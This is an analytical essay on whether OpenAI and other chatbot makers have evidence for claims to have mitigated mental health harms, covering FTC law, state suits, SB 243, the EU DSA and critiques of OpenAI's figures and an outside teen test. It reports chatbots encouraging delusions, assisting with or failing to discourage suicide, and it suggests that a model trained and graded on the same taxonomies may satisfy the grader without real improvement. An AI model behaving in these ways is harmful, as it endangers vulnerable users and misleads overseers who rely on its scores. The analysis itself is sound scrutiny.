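The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy on substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Without one, the claim breaks the law even if it later turns out to be true. A developer therefore needs evidence that it has mitigated a harm before it says so.

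The amount of evidence a lab needs depends on what the claim is, how much damage a false claim would do, how much the research would cost and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For claims about health or safety, the FTC generally requires *competent and reliable scientific evidence*, meaning research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts as accurate. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which covers health apps, says that health benefit claims generally need randomised controlled trials in humans. It also warns against relying on favourable results that a company found only by searching the data afterwards.

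The FTC has applied this standard to software. In 2016 Lumos Labs, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million over claims that its games could improve performance at work and delay memory loss. People who practise the games get better at them, but the company needed evidence that they also improved memory and performance in everyday life. Tests of a chatbot's responses have a similar limitation, because they don't measure whether its users come to less harm.

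In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained the detector mainly on academic writing, and its accuracy was 53% in a test on general text. The case involved no health claim, but it shows that a good test result doesn't substantiate a claim about how a product performs in other conditions.

#### Is "mitigated" a factual claim?

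These rules cover objective claims, so they apply to "we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" if that statement is objective. The law allows opinion and *puffery*, which is vague praise that no reasonable customer takes literally, such as "the best coffee in town".

OpenAI could reasonably argue that Altman's sentence was an opinion. It contained no number, comparison or time period, and it didn't identify the issues. Readers may take a chief executive's X post about the company's plans as optimism rather than a report of a result. "Mitigate" can also describe an effort, and in OpenAI's published safety process, mitigating a risk comes before checking whether the mitigation worked. On that reading, Altman said only that the company had taken steps, which is true.

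The post might not be advertising. US courts give more protection to public debate than to commercial speech, and a company's views on AI and mental health are partly public debate. The FTC would have to be careful, because a rule that punished every hopeful remark about safety would encourage companies to say nothing.

The opposite case starts from how an ordinary user would understand the sentence. "Been able to mitigate" describes something that has already happened. Altman offered it as the reason OpenAI could "safely relax" restrictions, and steps that might not have worked wouldn't justify relaxing them. The claim is also testable, since studies can measure whether users of a new version suffer less harm. Users can't check for themselves whether a chatbot has become less likely to worsen a psychotic episode, as they can check whether coffee tastes good.

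Vague wording doesn't protect the company much. Under the FTC's policy on deception, if reasonable customers could understand a statement in several ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Calling the statement an opinion may not help either, because the policy also covers opinions that people reasonably take to imply facts. When the head of a company with private data on hundreds of millions of users says a problem is under control, people will assume the company has data to support the claim.

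As for advertising, Altman used the post to announce new features and say when adults could have them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that even a company's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, and Altman's post was much closer to a sales message than Nike's defence was.

The second case seems stronger to me, at least for a product announcement that combines "mitigate" with "safely", but no court has decided the question. "We are working to reduce these risks" would probably count as a statement of effort.

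If the claim is objective, the required evidence depends on how users understand "mitigated". If they understand that the new model gives fewer bad replies, a well-designed response test could be enough, because that is how experts measure replies. If they understand that fewer people are being harmed, the FTC's guidance points towards a randomised trial. OpenAI could object that a trial large enough to detect a change in suicides would be impractical, and the FTC does consider cost. But when the right study is impractical, a company can make a narrower claim, such as "our new model gave fewer harmful replies in our tests", which needs much less evidence than "we have mitigated the harm".

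#### The FTC's demands

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

A later FTC investigation could lead to a case. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies amid scrutiny of AI security incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. The FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas on 14 October, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios the next day in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Axios' source said that each demand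 runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source also said that the agency planned to make executives testify about their products.

The reported demands don't mention suicide, delusions or dependence. The investigation seems to be mainly about security, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence that the FTC doubts any company's mitigation claims. The request for marketing materials is still relevant because investigators can compare the companies' public statements with their internal records on safeguards to check whether they had evidence for a safety claim when they made it.

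#### The state suits

The eight states' suits against OpenAI deal directly with psychological harm. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. Florida had filed its own suit in June. OpenAI points to its protections for different age groups and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

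These are allegations, and examples of terrible conversations can't show how often they happen, but the states may not need to prove that. If a company tells parents that a product is safe for children, a pattern of serious failures that the company knew about could make the statement misleading even if the failures were rare. A claim to have *mitigated* a harm is harder to attack with examples, because it implies that some harm remains. To show that such a claim is false, a state would need evidence that the harm hadn't fallen, and OpenAI owns most of the relevant data.

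The burden of proof varies by state and by plaintiff. In California, for instance, officials can require an advertiser to produce the evidence behind a factual claim, while private plaintiffs generally have to prove that the claim is false. If any of the suits reaches discovery, the documents could show what OpenAI had measured before it described its product as safe.

### Duties to measure and report

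Two other laws apply whether or not a company advertises its chatbot as safe.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some characters in video games. ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, although OpenAI doesn't sell it mainly as a companion. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to a crisis service, and must publish the details on their websites. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

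From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. As enacted, the law requires each report to include the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year, the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways.

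The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 2,000 users of a chatbot have suicidal thoughts in a year and it refers half of them to a crisis line, so the operator reports 1,000 referrals. The next year, the same number of users have suicidal thoughts, but the operator has improved the detector, so the chatbot refers 90% of them and the operator reports 1,800. The count rose by 80% because the chatbot got better, but the same rise could mean that more users were suicidal. The count would also rise if the chatbot gave a hotline number in response to every sad remark. To interpret the count, the public would need to know how many people used the chatbot, how many were at risk and how many the detector missed.

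SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define them, so two companies could comply using methods that give very different results. The Columbia scale would qualify if the operator asked users its questions. Operators will probably prefer to run automated classifiers on conversations, and whether those are evidence-based should depend on their error rates on real conversations. The law doesn't clearly require operators to publish those error rates, or even how much suicidal ideation they find.

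The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a broader assessment from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These services must assess the systemic risks they create, including serious negative consequences for people's mental well-being, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A chatbot built into Instagram or Facebook could come under this duty, since the Commission designated both platforms in 2023. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well over the threshold, but a designation that covered only web search would miss most conversations about loneliness or suicide.

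The Act requires measures to mitigate these risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A company that had taken steps without finding out whether they worked would have trouble showing that they were effective. A company must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish a report on its risks and what it did about them. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

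The Act doesn't prescribe a study design, so a company could try to satisfy the auditors with response tests alone. But it lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether a company's measures are adequate. With data on which users got a new safeguard and when, researchers could compare outcomes across countries or release dates without relying on the company's analysis. They would still need data from outside the company to find out what happened to users who left.

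## What the labs publish, set against these standards

The law rarely requires developers to measure whether their users come to harm, so outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI published the main evidence for its mitigation claim on 27 October 2025, two weeks after Altman's post. It reported how often its updated GPT-5 model fell short of the behaviour it wanted, how clinicians rated the model, how the model did on automated tests, and how many users show signs of crisis. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures detailed enough for outsiders to check against one another.

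### One update measured three ways

The table shows what OpenAI reported for each kind of harm. The last column converts the automated scores into reductions in bad replies, so that they can be compared with the rest. For instance, when the share of acceptable replies rises from 27% to 92%, the share of bad ones falls from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

| Harm | Fall in bad replies, real traffic | Fall in bad replies, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies, automated test | Implied fall in bad replies |
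|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

Depending on the measure, bad replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania fell by between 39% and 89%. The measures also differ on where OpenAI made the most progress. Clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the automated test showed the smallest.

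Part of the explanation is that the baselines differ. The traffic figures compare the update with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025, and the automated scores compare it with "the previous GPT-5 model". The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, which is older. But this should have made the clinicians' figures larger. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, the company reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining ones, the total reduction since GPT-4o would be at least

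1 − (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 74%.

The clinicians found a 39% improvement with GPT-5, while OpenAI's headline range was 65 to 80%. The figures are compatible because they come from different sets of conversations, and the clinicians read particularly difficult ones. But the headline range is the more flattering of OpenAI's two results.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI uses the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much by a clinician's own standards. That would produce roughly the pattern in the table, where the automated judge's ratings are more favorable than the clinicians' in every row.

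The clinicians' figures are also less precise than they look. The clinicians rated 677 replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems. If half came from each model and the clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. OpenAI published no confidence intervals, and it doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

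The traffic figures come closest to the exposure reading of "mitigated", but they leave out the starting rate. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both reductions of 65%, but the first removes far more bad replies from the same traffic. The figures also count replies rather than people, so the number of users who got at least one bad reply could have fallen by much more or much less than 65%.

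### The company's definition of a good reply

In these figures, a reply counts as bad if it doesn't fully comply with taxonomies that OpenAI wrote and reviewed with outside mental health experts. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the public can't tell from the figures how serious the bad replies were. Failing to suggest a break and agreeing that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts could each count as one failure, so a 65% reduction could come mostly from the milder kind.

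More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 took part. Each wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety, advised on the general approach, or did more than one of these. Some may therefore have graded a model that had learned from replies they had written.

OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and calls this "fair" reliability. Correcting for chance makes the agreement look weaker. If the clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, two of them answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. They actually disagreed 23 to 29% of the time, which gives

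1 − 0.29/0.5 = 0.42 to 1 − 0.23/0.5 = 0.54.

If they considered only 30% of the replies undesirable, the range is 0.31 to 0.45. The VERA-MH clinicians reached 0.77 on a similar scale, though they had trained together on a detailed form. OpenAI could easily have left out the disagreement, and publishing it helps readers judge how far to trust the other figures.

### Estimates of how many users are in crisis

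OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in each of the other two, although some people are in more than one group.

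These are counts of people who may need help, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it. A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by following the same accounts over time, as it did in its research on voice mode.

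OpenAI warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Without comparable figures, nobody can check whether a harm is declining, but it would be unreasonable to ask a company to keep using a bad detector. Statisticians usually handle this by measuring one period with both methods. Suppose the old method gives 0.15% for October, and the new one gives 0.12% for October and 0.11% for November. The real decline is about 8%, but comparing the November figure with the old October one would suggest 27%.

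Automated detectors do most of this work because people can't read so many conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is assigned to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that a small team read conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban accounts, and the company could tell the police if a threat was imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible, but it means the company usually won't learn what happened to a suicidal user after the conversation ended.

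OpenAI's October post doesn't report any outcomes for users, such as whether people using the new model had fewer suicidal thoughts, were less attached to ChatGPT or went to hospital less often.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that violated OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also described a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

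This admission matters because the people in the worst reported cases tended to have very long conversations. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. The accompanying chart covers requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, so it doesn't show whether the models also got better at handling someone who grows more manic over several hundred messages.

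OpenAI returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, which describes an update meant to help the model detect when earlier messages give an innocent-looking request a different meaning. The company also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. Another model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

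According to OpenAI, "safe-response performance" in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These percentages can't be compared with those from October, which measured the fall in bad replies. Safe replies increase by 50% whether they go from 20% to 30% of the total or from 60% to 90%, but bad replies fall by 12.5% in the first case and 75% in the second.

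No score can exceed 100%, so if OpenAI's 50% figure means the score rose by half, the earlier model scored 67% or lower. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier model scored 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT's model gave the wrong response in at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests before the update. In October, seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The two results are compatible because the May tests used a harder kind of case, but someone who had read only the October figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

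OpenAI also checked for some side effects. In everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Even with an average of 4.34, some summaries may be seriously wrong, and one that wrongly describes a user as suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them for as long as it keeps the summary.

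### A system card that reports a setback

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. It covers the models that ChatGPT began using on 6 August 2026, and OpenAI has released newer ones since. The tests are better in several ways than those from October 2025. Simulated users react to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and scored the previous model alongside the new one.

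The main measure is the share of the model's messages that don't break OpenAI's safety rules. This measure tends to make long conversations look safer than they are. If a model scores 99% and its failures are independent, about four in ten conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%). Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share, but OpenAI could report the actual figure. A chatbot that refused every distressed user could also score 100%, although it would have failed the October standard, which required desirable replies and not just harmless ones.

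OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. The two models did about equally well on mental health and emotional reliance. The company released Sol anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects "during online experimentation", which presumably means trying the model on real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

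Sol made the self-harm problem worse on the test reading, but may not have on the exposure reading. Real conversations are the better guide to what users receive, so OpenAI's decision could well have been right. But the card contains no numbers from the online experiment, and bad replies to suicidal users are so rare that even a large experiment could miss an increase. Suppose a million people used each version for a week, 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, and 5% of those received a bad reply. With only 75 such cases on each version, the results would still be compatible with the new version increasing the risk by more than a third.

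OpenAI's disclosure of the setback is more useful than another favourable percentage would have been, because readers can't tell what a company has left out if it publishes only improvements. The card also suggests that OpenAI already compares versions on real users before a full release. If it assigns users to versions at random, it could also measure how they are doing, to test whether the new version does less harm than the old one.

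The same card includes OpenAI's first published tests of how its models treat users under 18. The company describes gains on sexual content and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, but adds that none of the differences from the earlier models was statistically significant, so the results do not demonstrate a change.

### The first report on teenagers' use

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), average use was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes.

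These figures measure people's behaviour, so they are closer to measuring harm than figures about replies are. But the average is less reassuring than it seems because it can hide very heavy use by a few people. If 98% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 2% used it for 200, the average would be 13.8 minutes. The heaviest users are the main concern, and OpenAI would have to report separately on their sleep, schoolwork and friendships, which it can't see in chat logs.

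OpenAI offered the break figure as a sign that its measures were working, but there is no comparison group. Many conversations end within any given five minutes, particularly after a long session. The reminder did almost nothing if 45% of similar conversations would have ended without it, but worked very well if only 10% would have. OpenAI could easily find out by leaving out the reminder for a random sample of conversations.

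### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and more controls for parents. The product is a set of instructions, filters and features, rather than a separate model, that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

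Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, tested these protections before and after the launch. Its AI testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers, roughly half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

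#### Missed referrals

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. A reply passed if it named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. After the launch, ChatGPT gave none of these in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. It also fell short of the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines, which include suicide, disordered eating and beliefs that reflect impaired reality.

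The failures were mostly omissions. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But it talked "like a friend" when testers treated it like a person, despite OpenAI's new rules against implying that it has feelings. That behavior matters for emotional dependence, which a test of crisis replies wouldn't detect.

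Deciding beforehand which prompts needed a referral was good practice, because it stopped the testers from changing their minds after seeing the replies. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because, as the institute acknowledges, it can't separate the effect of the new teen features from that of any change in the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models on 6 August, in the middle of the first test period, so even the "before" results may cover two different products. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two effects. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed.

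None of this affects the finding about missed referrals after the launch, because that finding doesn't depend on a comparison with July. Like the labs' own tests, though, it is based on replies to invented users.

OpenAI answered that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. But ChatGPT may show more hotline numbers than before and still miss a quarter of the teenagers who need one. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would need to report the share of conversations in which a teenager needed help and none appeared.

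#### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to get an alert when ChatGPT detects a high-risk conversation. To find out what triggers one, the testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent. They posed as four invented teenagers, such as a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life after a breakup, in conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

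The institute received four alerts in its other tests, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about such topics. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the findings "inaccurate" because the accounts need about three hours to finish linking and most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and some hadn't, and that none produced a timely alert.

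OpenAI's objection is fair for the accounts that hadn't finished linking, which should be left out of the count. Even if only six accounts remained and none triggered an alert, the 95% upper limit on the share of such conversations that trigger one would be 39%, well below what most parents would expect. Parents also need to know about the three-hour gap, which OpenAI added to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the assessment.

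The conclusion about account history is less secure. The accounts that produced alerts were older and had received many more prompts. At least some were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could explain the result. A better test would repeat the same conversation on accounts that had been linked for a month and used only for homework.

The two sides also disagreed about teenagers who sign up as adults. The testers' adult accounts never switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age, with weaker protections in the meantime. A suicidal crisis can begin and end in that time, even though two weeks may be reasonable for a classifier.

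#### Who paid for the test

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, ABC News reports. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that the institute takes money from makers of the products it tests and states that it has full editorial control. Money from OpenAI would give the institute a reason to be lenient, so it doesn't explain the harsh rating, though money from a competitor might. An advocacy group also gets more attention for a warning than for an all-clear. The best protection against either bias is a test that others can repeat, and publishing the personas, dates and account settings is a good start.

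### The disclosures side by side

The table compares OpenAI's three main publications and the outside test on the standards that apply to trials.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis registered in advance | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Psychiatrists chose in advance which prompts needed a referral |
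| Comparator | GPT-5 from August, or GPT-4o for clinicians | ChatGPT without the update | The previous model | ChatGPT before the launch |
| Outcomes in people | None | Preference between replies in everyday chats | None | None |
| Follow-up of people | None | None | None, but OpenAI promises to keep monitoring replies | None |
| Missing data | Number of undetected crises unknown | Not applicable to invented conversations | No figures from the online experiment | Some alert tests ended before accounts had linked |
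| Independent access | Clinicians from OpenAI's own network | Experts from the same network | None mentioned for these tests | Outsiders ran the test on ordinary accounts |
| Data released | Percentages and two example replies | Percentages and average ratings | Scores for each test | Methods, personas and sample prompts |

The rows on outcomes and follow-up matter most for a claim about harm, and they are almost empty. OpenAI can produce this kind of evidence, as its trial with MIT shows, but it cites no similar trial of its safety updates in these three publications.

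The outside test does no better on those two rows, because Common Sense Media has no way to contact ChatGPT's real teenage users.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders have more access to the companies than they used to. On mental health, the clearest improvements are OpenAI's release of MentalHealthBench and the access that three companies gave Transluce for its August 2026 evaluation.

A newer programme on a different subject goes further. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week stay, which starts in early December. Transluce's staff will see internal tests, transcripts and at least one unreleased model. OpenAI covers the computing costs but isn't paying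 Transluce. OpenAI has to approve the people who take part and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help others judge the arrangement.

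Transluce's pilot is about whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviours such as deception and manipulation by the model. Suicide, delusions and dependence aren't among its stated subjects, but the same terms would suit them well. Without releasing any conversations, an embedded evaluator could check how many users the online experiment behind the August system card included and how it detected bad replies, and could publish the interval that OpenAI left out.

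### Other developers

OpenAI's publications can't show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character.AI or xAI has better evidence for its products. A company that publishes detailed figures also gives critics more to criticize, so the problems above are not a sign that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors.

Tests by outsiders allow some comparison between companies. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and others, and found that chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but couldn't safely deal with the full range of teenagers' mental health problems. Transluce's evaluation is more useful for comparing companies on the test reading, because it used the same simulated users to test models from all of these developers except Character.AI.

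Outside research can't replace a company's own data. Character.AI, for example, knows when it changed its models and moderation, but the researchers who surveyed its users a year apart couldn't see when those changes happened. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all received the FTC's 2025 orders about companion chatbots, and their answers could show whether any of them has looked at what happens to users after a safeguard is introduced.
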